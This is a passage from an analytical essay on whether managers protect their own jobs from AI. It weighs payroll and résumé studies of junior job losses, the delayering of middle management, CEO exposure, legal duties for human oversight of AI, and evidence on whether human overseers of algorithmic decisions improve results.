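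Start-up founders are a useful comparison because they have little reason to fear that a superior will abolish their job. Antoine Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a June 2026 working paper in which Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology firms. The firms had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold something that used generative AI.

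The founders' estimates of how much labour AI saved varied widely. On average they thought they would need 55% more employees to do the same work without it, but the median was 17%, and about 30% said they would need nobody extra. The average was 91% among founders who had deliberately built AI into their firm's workflows and 24% among those whose employees used it informally. Nobody measured the savings, and founders who had reorganised work around AI may have wanted to believe it was worth the trouble.

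Colaiacovo and Koning also ran an experiment about customer service. They asked the founders what share of enquiries AI could handle as well as a skilled person, and how likely they were to give the work to a person, to AI, or to a person working with AI. The average likelihood was 74% for a person with AI, 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. The founders then saw either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. Those who saw the optimistic version rated AI's ability about 5 percentage points higher than the others, and put the likelihood of letting it work alone about 4 points higher.

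Founders who agreed about AI's ability often disagreed about using it. Among those who thought it could match a skilled person on about half of enquiries, some were ready to let it work alone and others were not. Buteau suggests they may have been weighing customer relationships, the firm's reputation or the difficulty of recovering from mistakes. A department head who hesitates over the same software may have the same worries. So to show that a department head is protecting her job, a researcher would have to find that she is more reluctant than an owner with the same opinion of the software.

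Founders who build a company around AI have no existing managers to protect. According to *AI-Native Firms*, an INSEAD working paper on American start-ups, the shares of managers and entry-level workers at such firms are each about 15% lower than at comparable start-ups.

### Which tasks managers keep

Managers in German human resources (HR) departments who use AI tend to keep the tasks they value most. For *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) interviewed 14 people who manage, build, advise on or campaign about HR software, held discussions with advisers to employee representatives, and surveyed 410 HR managers. The managers described the automated tasks, such as entering data, scheduling and sorting applications, as tedious and of little value. They hoped to spend the time saved on strategy, developing talent and talking to people.

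For some employees, those tedious tasks had been the whole job. The head of HR at a software company said that clerks used to merge lists from different systems, but the company's own software now did this. Asked about the clerks' jobs, the HR head answered, "Yes, they have disappeared," and did not find this regrettable, because people with the right qualifications would move on to quite different work. A head of recruiting at another company said that nobody goes into recruiting to write scorecards and LinkedIn posts, so AI was taking over parts of the work that recruiters disliked.

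The HR managers drew this line themselves, and most of their own work fell on the side safe from automation. They may have been protecting their jobs, but routine work may also be easier to automate. Software that predicts which employees will leave or deserve promotion would compete most directly with their judgement, and few departments made much use of it. Kalff and Simbeck give several reasons for this that are unrelated to protecting the managers' jobs. These systems need a lot of consistent data, but many companies' data is scattered across branches. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German companies, also have a legal say over software that can monitor staff.

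The managers' hopes may not match their employers' plans. When the survey asked why employers had introduced AI, most respondents cited efficiency, lower costs or simpler processes, and goals such as developing the workforce ranked lower. An employer who buys software to save money may not want to pay for all the strategic work that managers plan to do with the time it frees. If AI took over half the administrative work of the head of claims, she could propose spending the time on strategy, but the chief executive could suggest she run a second department instead.

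People outside HR also keep the judgement and give AI the work around it. *Organizing Around AI*, which draws on interviews with engineers and managers, describes people using AI to summarise, fill in templates and sort cases while they make the main decision. It also describes people using AI for the central work of their role when that work is easy to verify. Managers' decisions are often hard to check, which may be another reason managers keep them.

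### Selling AI to the person it threatens

A company that sells AI to managers has to persuade someone whose job the product may shrink. In a working paper summarised by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Narayandas and Zhang call such products "self-disruptive technologies". These improve the buyer's results while weakening the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the approving manager's role. One of their examples is a procurement manager who delays a cost-cutting tool because it would centralise the decisions that give her influence.

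They recommend letting the manager overrule the AI, promising her a new role, redefining her present role around harder judgements, presenting the AI as an aid to her analysis, and having a senior executive back the change. They argue that these measures work only together. If she can overrule the AI but it still does the core of her work, she keeps some control but feels that her expertise is useless.

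Narayandas and Zhang offer this as a way to get useful technology adopted, and the summary gives no data on whether it works. It may also let managers' interests influence automation without any manager refusing anything. A vendor who wants the head of claims to sign a contract has good reason to add a screen where she approves difficult cases, whether or not the company needs her to. Competing insurers would buy the same product, so competition would do little to remove the screen.

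Managers under pressure from above may promote AI instead of holding it back. Enriquez (2026), in *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, describes interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months. With few other jobs available, they felt they had to satisfy executives who wanted AI to succeed and could track how often each team used it. Some pretended that AI had written an error-free draft when it had produced no usable ones. Some felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their exciting uses of AI.

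These managers were protecting their jobs by exaggerating what AI could do. The cutters in the Pakistani soccer-ball firms also misled their employers, but by making a useful tool look bad. Exaggeration could be worse for junior staff. If the head of claims reports that AI now settles routine claims when her clerks are still quietly correcting its decisions, the chief executive may cut the clerks first, even though the software can't replace them.

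Enriquez's article is an opinion piece, and she does not say how many of the 50 managers behaved this way or how she chose them. But it gives a reason to distrust figures on how much managers use AI. Company records will show a manager as an enthusiastic user even if she runs a system only for show, to keep it from changing her role, or conceals that it doesn't work.

### What managers say about their own jobs

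Most figures on whether managers think AI could replace them come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Maddison's *Many managers want to replace workers with AI* reports a survey of more than 3,000 managers, apparently by a firm that sells AI software. About 64% thought AI could match or beat experienced managers' output and productivity, and half feared it would lower pay for their own positions. Only 40% thought their teams would operate well without human employees, so, taken literally, the managers considered themselves easier to replace than their staff.

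It would be unwise to take this literally, because the survey asked different questions about managers and teams, and the article doesn't describe how the company found its respondents. In the same survey, 41% hoped to replace workers with AI that year, and 48% thought they would gain financially from doing so. The company sells AI software, so it benefits from publishing numbers like these. Boston Consulting Group also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on AI. It found that half of chief executives thought their job stability depended on getting AI right, but that concerns the fear of failing with AI rather than the fear of being replaced by it.

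In the workshops on AI "clones" of managers, 13 managers and 10 workers imagined future software that could attend meetings and make decisions in a manager's place. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* reports that both groups worried about whether they would remain irreplaceable, and that participants thought clones might flatten hierarchies. So the managers who argued there that their higher-order decisions were hard to automate were not entirely confident about it. The workshops can show what managers worry about but not how common the worries are, because few people took part and the scenarios were invented.

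Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, have released AI avatars of themselves, and other executives have used such systems for financial updates, meetings and routine messages to staff. Top executives risk little by automating part of their own work, because few people are in a position to conclude that the company could do without them. But if a deputy in the claims department had an avatar that ran the weekly meeting as well as she did, the head of claims would have a reason to merge her job with another deputy's.

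## Which jobs have gone first since 2022

The German managers in Rost and Stephany's survey were only slightly more likely to expect AI to reduce hiring of juniors than of experienced staff. American payroll records since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show a much larger difference between the two groups.

### Juniors who never got the job

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, with occupations divided into fifths by their exposure to AI on Eloundou and colleagues' scale. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment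 in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

On the same measure, the shortfall a year earlier was 15%. The often-quoted 13% comes from the first version of the study, in August 2025, which adjusted for firm-wide changes. Because the number of older employees kept rising, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the sample. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

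Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, so a developer aged 23 and one aged 45 have the same score. If only the younger one's prospects got worse, senior people may have been protecting each other. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that the two do different work. Young workers rely mainly on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge gained through practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

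In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell behind by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before. Adopters hired far fewer juniors, though they also lost slightly fewer of their existing ones.

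After 2023, firms that adopted AI became less likely to list tasks that AI could do in advertisements for junior posts, but not in those for senior posts. Firms may have automated these tasks only for people without influence, or the tasks in senior posts may be harder to hand over completely. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that people tended to hand over the whole task to Anthropic's Claude when it was typical of junior occupations, and to use Claude as an aid when it was typical of senior ones, which gives some support to the second explanation.

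The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, sooner than firms usually reorganise around a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, because leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing somebody later. They could not test this directly. If they are right, which jobs went first depended more on managers' forecasts than on what the software could already do. A head of claims at an insurer can easily believe that AI will settle routine claims in two years, and so leave her clerks' vacancies unfilled. She is less likely to predict that AI will replace her, and she can protect her own job without ever having to reject any software.

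### Interest rates, over-hiring and ageing

The main challenge to these findings comes from two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*. They found that job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades. That was more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, insurance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. These industries suffer when interest rates rise.

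They also describe how a general hiring freeze alone shrinks the youngest age group. Suppose a profession has the same number of people at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them, even though nobody has chosen to protect older workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as would be expected in a general freeze.

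Their argument about timing has weakened since, because the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall did not simply undo an earlier boom. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records instead of ADP's and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% over ten quarters. Interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the decline relative to other industries.

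The point about ageing is harder to answer because it applies to any hiring freeze, whether high interest rates or AI caused it. During a freeze, juniors can go first without any manager deciding that they should.

Something similar has happened without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. After allowing for what happened in other industries, young workers in exposed industries fell behind older ones by about 15% in the first episode, 18% in the second and 16% in the recent one. But in the two recessions, exposed industries lost older workers as well as young ones, while this time the number of older workers held steady or rose slightly. That fits an explanation based on AI and codified knowledge, or on senior people protecting themselves, better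 than it fits an ordinary slump.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) list further reasons for caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Several studies of national survey data find no clear effect of AI on jobs. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, explain why such results are weak evidence that AI has not cut jobs. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned all of the saved time into job cuts, the two survey comparisons that Meng and Chen reran could not have ruled out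 cuts of that size.

These figures also help show whether AI could explain the loss of junior jobs. If one worker in thirty is a young person in an exposed job, a 19% shortfall in that group equals about 0.6% of all jobs, which is less than the time saved. AI could account for the whole shortfall, but only if employers made a large share of the savings by employing fewer young people.

The effects of interest rates and AI are easier to separate in Sweden, because its central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues found that job advertisements began to fall that April in occupations both more and less exposed to AI, with no clear further drop after November. But by the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same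 employer, while employment of people aged 31 to 49 was essentially unaffected. Interest rates seem to explain why there were fewer vacancies in Sweden, but not why young workers did worse in exposed jobs.

Swedish employers generally have to dismiss the most recent recruits first, so the law protects senior staff whether or not their managers want it to. That can't fully explain the cuts in junior hiring, since American firms have made the same cuts without such a general rule.

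Lodefalk and his co-authors note that a similar study in Finland found no comparable effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out any effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young Danes did lose ground in jobs exposed to AI, but the losses were not concentrated at workplaces that encouraged its use. This is hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's results, unless Danish employers were also acting on forecasts, or American adopters differ from other firms in some way that the comparison did not account for.

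### The middle was thinning before AI arrived

Ewens and Giroud found limited evidence that American firms removed layers of management after adopting AI. For this question, their October 2025 draft uses data on 1,491 firms from 2016 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT's release. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's job advertisements that listed AI skills. A rise of ten percentage points in that share, which would be large for most firms, was associated with about 6% fewer layers, or roughly half a layer in a firm with ten. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce one at least this strong up to one time in ten.

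The estimated number of layers also depends heavily on the method. The average firm had ten in that draft and has six in the latest version. Ewens and Giroud now also report that firms facing greater threats from competitors' products have flatter hierarchies, so some companies would have removed managers even without buying any AI.

Small firms also have fewer managers per worker than they used to. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that each manager now has nearly six workers, up from a little over three in 2019, according to an analysis of 8,500 small businesses by Gusto, a payroll company. Generative AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the change is large and is measured from 2019. Quartz, using Revelio Labs data, reports that openings for middle managers fell by about 42% from their peak in April 2022 to late 2025. Advertisements for other jobs exposed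 to AI peaked at about the same time, so high interest rates may have reduced both.

Amazon's cuts are the best-known case. According to AEEN's press release *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management*, the company required its divisions to raise the number of workers per manager by 15% by early 2025. A division with 100 workers and ten managers could keep only about 8.7 managers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed past growth, saying that a company that hires a lot of people ends up with a lot of middle managers. If he was right, Amazon was undoing years of empire building, much as the firms in Braverman's account eventually got rid of their surplus secretaries. According to the same press release, Microsoft's security teams went from 5.5 people per manager to 10.

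Huxiu's *2026年Q1全球科技裁员近半归因AI，中层管理者成重灾区* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, states without giving a source that middle managers in grades L5 to L7 made up 78% of the 30,000 people Amazon dismissed. Those grades also include experienced engineers who manage nobody, so even if the figure is accurate, it does not show what share of those dismissed were managers.

In these companies the chief executive ordered the cuts and they fell on middle managers, as Pinsonneault and Kraemer's framework predicts when top managers make the decisions. Among retailers, Target cut 1,800 jobs and CVS cut 2,900, none of them in shops. Owners with no personal stake in whose jobs went might have done the same, because AI is better at office work than at stocking shelves, and because a company can cut a head-office job without closing a shop.

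If firms are following AI's capabilities, they should at first have fewer workers per expert, as in Xu and colleagues' model. The AI adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study fit this pattern, with fewer juniors per senior employee. The rising number of workers per manager does not fit, if managers are the experts. Firms may be keeping people who know the work well and shedding people who mainly coordinate it. Or the two trends may have separate causes, with AI behind only the fall in juniors per senior employee.

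### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

American employers blamed AI for close to 21,000 job cuts in November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), and layoffs rose in consumer goods and insurance. By the start of October, Duarte had counted more than 170,000 employees affected in 2026 in his *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), which he has kept up to date. Official statistics show that American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month, so the November cuts were less than 2% of a typical month's total.

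The reasons employers give for layoffs are also unreliable. A chief executive who dismisses 500 people sounds more forward-looking if he says AI now does their work than if he admits that sales are poor or that he hired too many people in 2021. Chief executives who think their own jobs depend on succeeding with AI have a further reason to attribute layoffs to it. Some may instead understate AI's role to avoid conflict with staff or politicians.

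Company announcements miss the largest effect researchers have found, a drop in the hiring of juniors, because companies don't announce the people they did not hire. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes most of the lower employment among the young to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, and little of it to layoffs. Announcements probably give a better picture of cuts to middle managers and head-office staff, because companies that want fewer of them quickly have to dismiss them. Even for these jobs, as Banerjee and colleagues warn, press reports are not evidence that AI eliminated the posts.

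### The top

There are too few chief executives and other top executives for payroll or résumé data to show whether their jobs are disappearing. Counting management layers doesn't show this either, because a firm that flattens its hierarchy removes layers below the chief executive and always keeps the top one. Fortune (2025), in an article on what it calls "the Great Flattening", describes disappearing entry-level roles and thinner layers of management, but it describes only new power dynamics among top executives.

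Some evidence suggests that AI could do much of a chief executive's work. Huxiu reports that 47% of chief executives think AI could automate most or all of their own job. It also reports that in a simulation at Cambridge University, AI did better than human chief executives on 99% of day-to-day management, but did worse when something unforeseen happened. Huxiu does not describe how the researchers scored the decisions, so the 99% is best read as "nearly all the routine ones".

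An AI that does better than a chief executive in most years may still be worse for the company overall. Suppose it earns the company £1 million a year more than the chief executive would in ordinary years, but loses £30 million more in a crisis that comes once in twenty years. Over those twenty years, the company ends up £11 million worse off. The board might then do best to let software run the ordinary years and keep a person on call for the crisis, at much less than a chief executive's full salary, but the chief executive has no reason to propose this.

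Huxiu's article also argues that middle managers protected top executives by gathering and filtering information for them, which gave those executives a view of the company that nobody else had. If AI shows everyone the same figures and analysis, top executives lose that advantage. A board that could see what the chief executive sees could more easily judge whether his decisions were better than the software's. On this argument, a chief executive who removes layers of management to save money may unintentionally make his own job easier to question.

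### Comparing the losses with each explanation

Shielding and capability lead to the same expectation for some groups of workers and to different ones for others.

| | If managers shield their own posts | If capability and cost decide | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Juniors in exposed jobs** | Losses | Losses, if AI handles codified work best | Losses, mostly through less hiring |
| **Experienced staff with no say over technology** | Losses | Few losses, if their knowledge is tacit | No comparable losses |
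| **Middle managers** | Few losses if they choose the systems, more if their superiors do | Losses once AI can coordinate work | Fewer per worker, in a trend that began earlier |
| **Top executives** | No losses | Few losses, if crises need a person | No sign of losses |

Most experienced people in exposed occupations are ordinary employees, such as customer service agents and developers in their forties, who have no authority over what their company automates. A manager protecting only her own job would have no more reason to spare them than a new graduate, and more reason to cut them if they earn more. Yet they have fared much better than young workers. Something other than managers' self-protection must be keeping them in work, whether that is their tacit knowledge, the cost and unpleasantness of dismissing people, or hiring freezes, which shut out new workers but leave existing staff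 in place. The same factor would also protect managers, most of whom are experienced employees too, so the safety of senior people is weak evidence that managers have shielded themselves.

Research on earlier AI supports the same conclusion. Ewens and Giroud cite work by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, who found that firms that advertised more AI jobs tended to have a higher share of junior employees. That work covered the 2010s, when AI mostly made predictions from company data. Generative AI writes text and code, as many juniors do, and firms that adopt it have cut junior hiring. Senior people presumably had as much influence over technology in the 2010s as they have now, so if their self-interest had set the order of automation, juniors should have lost out both times. However, the two studies measure adoption and seniority differently, and neither shows that AI caused the difference.

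The loss of middle-management jobs is evidence against the idea that managers in general spare themselves. It doesn't contradict the decision-rights view, under which a layer of managers is safe only while it chooses the systems. The losses also fit Banerjee and colleagues' prediction that pressure to replace people can peak in the middle of the hierarchy, which doesn't depend on managers' self-interest. Companies began cutting middle managers before generative AI and have continued since, so a researcher would need to know who chose the software at each company, and when, to tell these explanations apart.

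Shielding is hardest to rule out among chief executives. If they are right about how much of their own work AI could do, their jobs are highly exposed with no visible losses, as we would expect if they were being shielded. But automating the post means paying a fixed cost to save only one salary, and the simulation suggests that AI still fails at the moments that matter most. A year's trial of the software alongside the chief executive would show whether it can handle those moments only if the year included a crisis.

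## Why people are kept to oversee AI, and who they are

Some of the experienced people who have kept their jobs since 2022 now spend part of their day checking what AI produces. A company might pay for this because the AI makes mistakes, because the law requires a person to be involved, or because a manager has arranged things so that the company needs her. If a head of claims proposed letting software settle claims while she signed off the difficult ones, she would probably mention errors and the law even if her real aim was to keep her job. The real reason affects how long the job will last, because better software should remove the need for a job that exists to catch errors but won't remove one that exists to protect the person in it.

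### Errors that look like correct answers

Older software usually either gave the right answer or obviously failed, but generative AI's mistakes can look correct to anybody who doesn't know the subject. Xu and colleagues argue that people therefore have to check its output, which is a new kind of work. A company that automates claims handling has to keep some people who could have handled the claims themselves.

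How many clerks a department keeps depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a department has 80 clerks, and each needs six minutes to settle a routine claim by hand. Software now settles the claims, and a clerk checks each result in two minutes. In one case out of twenty, she finds a mistake and redoes the claim. Each claim then takes her 2.3 minutes on average, so 31 clerks can do the work of 80. If mistakes are harder to spot and checking takes five minutes, the average is 5.3 minutes and the department still needs 71 clerks. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a chief executive who knows only its error rate can't tell how many clerks he needs.

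In Xu and colleagues' model, an AI that can handle more tasks does not automatically make fewer mistakes, so people will not necessarily do less checking as AI improves. They cite evidence from 2024 for this, and newer AI systems may behave differently.

Managers also supervise people, and AI can take over some of that work, such as passing on information and following up on progress. Farach, who works at Microsoft, models what happens if AI can't take over all of it. Each subordinate uses up a share *c* of a manager's time, where

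*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the amount of AI the company has, and *γ* is how effectively the AI cuts routine coordination. The floor, *f*, is the time each subordinate still needs no matter how much AI the company buys. A manager can supervise at most 1/*c* people.

Suppose each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time, and AI can cut that only to 2%. Before AI, a manager can supervise ten people. When AI has made half of the possible cut, each subordinate takes 6%, and a manager can supervise nearly seventeen. As the company adds more AI, that number rises towards fifty but never passes it. A company with 1,000 workers would eventually need 20 managers instead of 100. (Counting the managers' own managers as well, Farach's formula gives about 111 before and just over 20 after.) If AI could cut the time to zero, there would be no limit on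 how many people a manager could supervise, and the company would need hardly any managers.

The floor stands for decisions that commit a company to one course when it can't cheaply try the others first. Farach's example is a newsroom, where software can write up minor news items but an editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story. In a claims department, such a decision might be whether to accuse a customer of fraud. If a company can cheaply try every option and compare the results, computing power can settle the decision without a manager.

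Nobody has measured the floor. Farach assumes it exists and cites as support a benchmark in which Pan and colleagues tested AI models on choices from real software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. However, Pan and colleagues did not report how well people make the same choices without that evidence, and people might do no better. Training also improved the models' scores, so the floor may fall.

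Farach notes that a floor might come from uncertainty, from the better judgement of some managers, or from the need to hold somebody accountable, and the model cannot distinguish between these causes. If accountability is the cause, a company may need a manager to sign a decision that software could make just as well.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known duty to oversee AI. It applies to uses the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, dismissal, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary insurance claims. Suppliers have to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Companies that use them have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI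 built into products that already have their own safety rules. So the Act isn't the reason today's oversight posts exist, except at companies that are preparing early.

The Platform Work Directive applies sooner, but to fewer people. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, set their pay and fire them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The directive gives these workers the right to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

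Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside them. About half of the other states were still debating legislation.

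In the United States, some of the rules come from the states. Since January 2025, health insurers in California can't let software alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary; a licensed clinician must make the decision. In October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a broader bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

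A right to human review may create few jobs. Suppose a delivery platform closes 1,000 riders' accounts a month and every rider asks for a review. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each case, the reviews take 500 hours, or work for three or four people. If she spends three minutes, they take 50 hours, or about a third of one person's month. Either way, the platform could say that a person had reviewed every case, but only a reviewer with half an hour could find much that the software had missed.

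Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. The policies can then do harm, because officials adopt a faulty algorithm believing that the overseer will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, agency leaders and the companies that sold the system can blame the front-line worker. Overseers struggle partly because they lack time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) gives the example of the people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging them anyway.

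Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both. A company's board could apply a similar rule to oversight posts by asking whoever proposes one for evidence that the person in it will catch errors. This would make it harder for managers to invent such posts for themselves.

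### When managers decide what needs judgement

A manager can keep unneeded posts without inventing new ones, because the company usually relies on her to say how much of her work needs a person. Suppose the floor in Farach's model, the share of a manager's time that each subordinate will always need, is really 2%, but managers tell the chief executive it is 5%. The company then plans for 20 workers per manager instead of 50, and keeps 50 managers for its 1,000 workers when 20 would do. If each costs as much as one of the head of claims' deputies, the 30 extra managers cost about £1.5 million a year. Some managers may sincerely believe the 5% figure, since people tend to think their own decisions are difficult.

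A manager who says the company will still need her can also make that true by not recording the reasons for her decisions. AI needs past examples that include those reasons to learn how to settle disputed claims. If a deputy settles disputes by telephone and records only the amount paid, the AI has little to learn from, and the company will still need her in five years. Taylor's machinists had the same advantage before he measured their work.

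However, not every self-interested manager would exaggerate how much time her staff need. In Farach's model, managers who can supervise more people earn more. Under the model's pay rule, and with workers' share of output at 65%, a manager with a floor of 2% eventually earns about 80% more than one with a floor of 5%. A manager who expects to be one of the twenty survivors therefore has a reason to understate how much her team needs her, while one who expects to lose her position has a reason to overstate it. The chief executive could learn something from which managers make each claim.

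Other evidence that managers want people to oversee AI doesn't make their motives clear. The German managers who rated human review as important even for simple tasks may have been protecting jobs, or they may have seen the software make mistakes. Middle managers who control the software can choose a system that flags claims for them to review over one that settles claims itself, but the system that flags claims may also be safer.

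### Testing whether the overseer helps

The most direct test is whether decisions improve when a person can overrule the machine. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied something close to this at 15 firms that employed people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

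People the firms hired after introducing the test stayed about 25% longer than those they hired before. Longer stays mattered because the typical worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. But managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available, or a red one when a yellow or green one was. On average, they did this about a fifth as often as they could have.

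In data on 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher made hires who left 6–7% sooner, or about six days sooner for a worker who would have stayed 99. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. Hoffman and colleagues also found that greens who were passed over for a red but hired later stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. At the firms that measured output per hour, overruling the test did not bring in more productive workers either.

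Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many managers were biased or mistaken. Their model allows for a manager who favours applicants she likes and for one who overestimates her ability to read people. The study shows that a manager can sincerely exercise judgement, and look necessary to the company, while making its decisions worse. It does not show shielding, because neither type of manager is trying to protect her job.

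The study did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would look as though she had ignored the test. This explanation is less likely because the results held up among groups of applicants with plenty of greens. The managers were recruiters who generally did not work with the people they hired, and the jobs were simple. A manager's judgement may be worth more in complicated work, as it was in research Hoffman and colleagues cite on a high-skilled profession. No firm hired strictly by the test, so we don't know whether the software would have done better alone.

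An insurer could run the same kind of test on its deputies. Suppose a deputy who reviews the software's difficult claims costs £50,000 a year and changes 500 decisions, and that each correct change saves the company £300 while each wrong one loses it £300. An independent panel judges the changes without knowing who made which decision. If she was right 400 times and wrong 100 times, she has saved the company £90,000 and is worth her salary. If she was right 275 times and wrong 225 times, she has saved it only £15,000. The insurer should also slip in some claims with known errors, to help show whether a reviewer who changes nothing had nothing to correct or has stopped reading.

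A post can fail this test and still exist for legal reasons, so researchers need another way to identify posts that exist because of the law. They can use the Platform Work Directive, which is taking effect at different times in different countries. If the directive leads platforms to create reviewers' posts, platforms should add them in Italy and Estonia before countries that missed the deadline. This comparison will be less informative if a platform uses one procedure across the EU. The postponement of the AI Act's duties allows a similar test, because a company that would create a post only to comply with the Act could now wait until late 2027.

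Managers' self-interest does not necessarily explain the remaining posts, since a company may be wrong about what its software can do. Farach recommends identifying which decisions are costly, slow or impossible to reverse before looking at how many people each manager supervises. Outsiders could list those decisions for an insurer without knowing who signs off on them. If the head of claims mainly signs off on decisions that the outsiders think the company could easily reverse, she is probably not there to prevent disasters.

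A manager's holiday is an easier way to test whether her oversight is needed. If a clerk signs the difficult claims while the head of claims is away for two weeks, and the error rate does not change, she was not needed to sign them. If the claims pile up until she returns, either she is needed or she has made sure that nobody else may sign them.

A company can also test a manager's objection to AI by guaranteeing her a job. Narayandas and Zhang suggest promising a manager a new role so that she will accept AI. If she then agrees that software can settle the difficult claims, her earlier objection was probably about her own job. If she still objects, the company should take the objection more seriously.

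### Authority without blame, and blame without authority

An overseer does little good if she can't change what the machine does. She needs the right to overrule it, enough information and time to know when she should, and an employer who won't punish her for doing so. Many overseers lack at least one of these but are still blamed when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person nearest the controls absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and bought it.

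One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The plant's designers had provided no instrument that showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which the automatic system had correctly started. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

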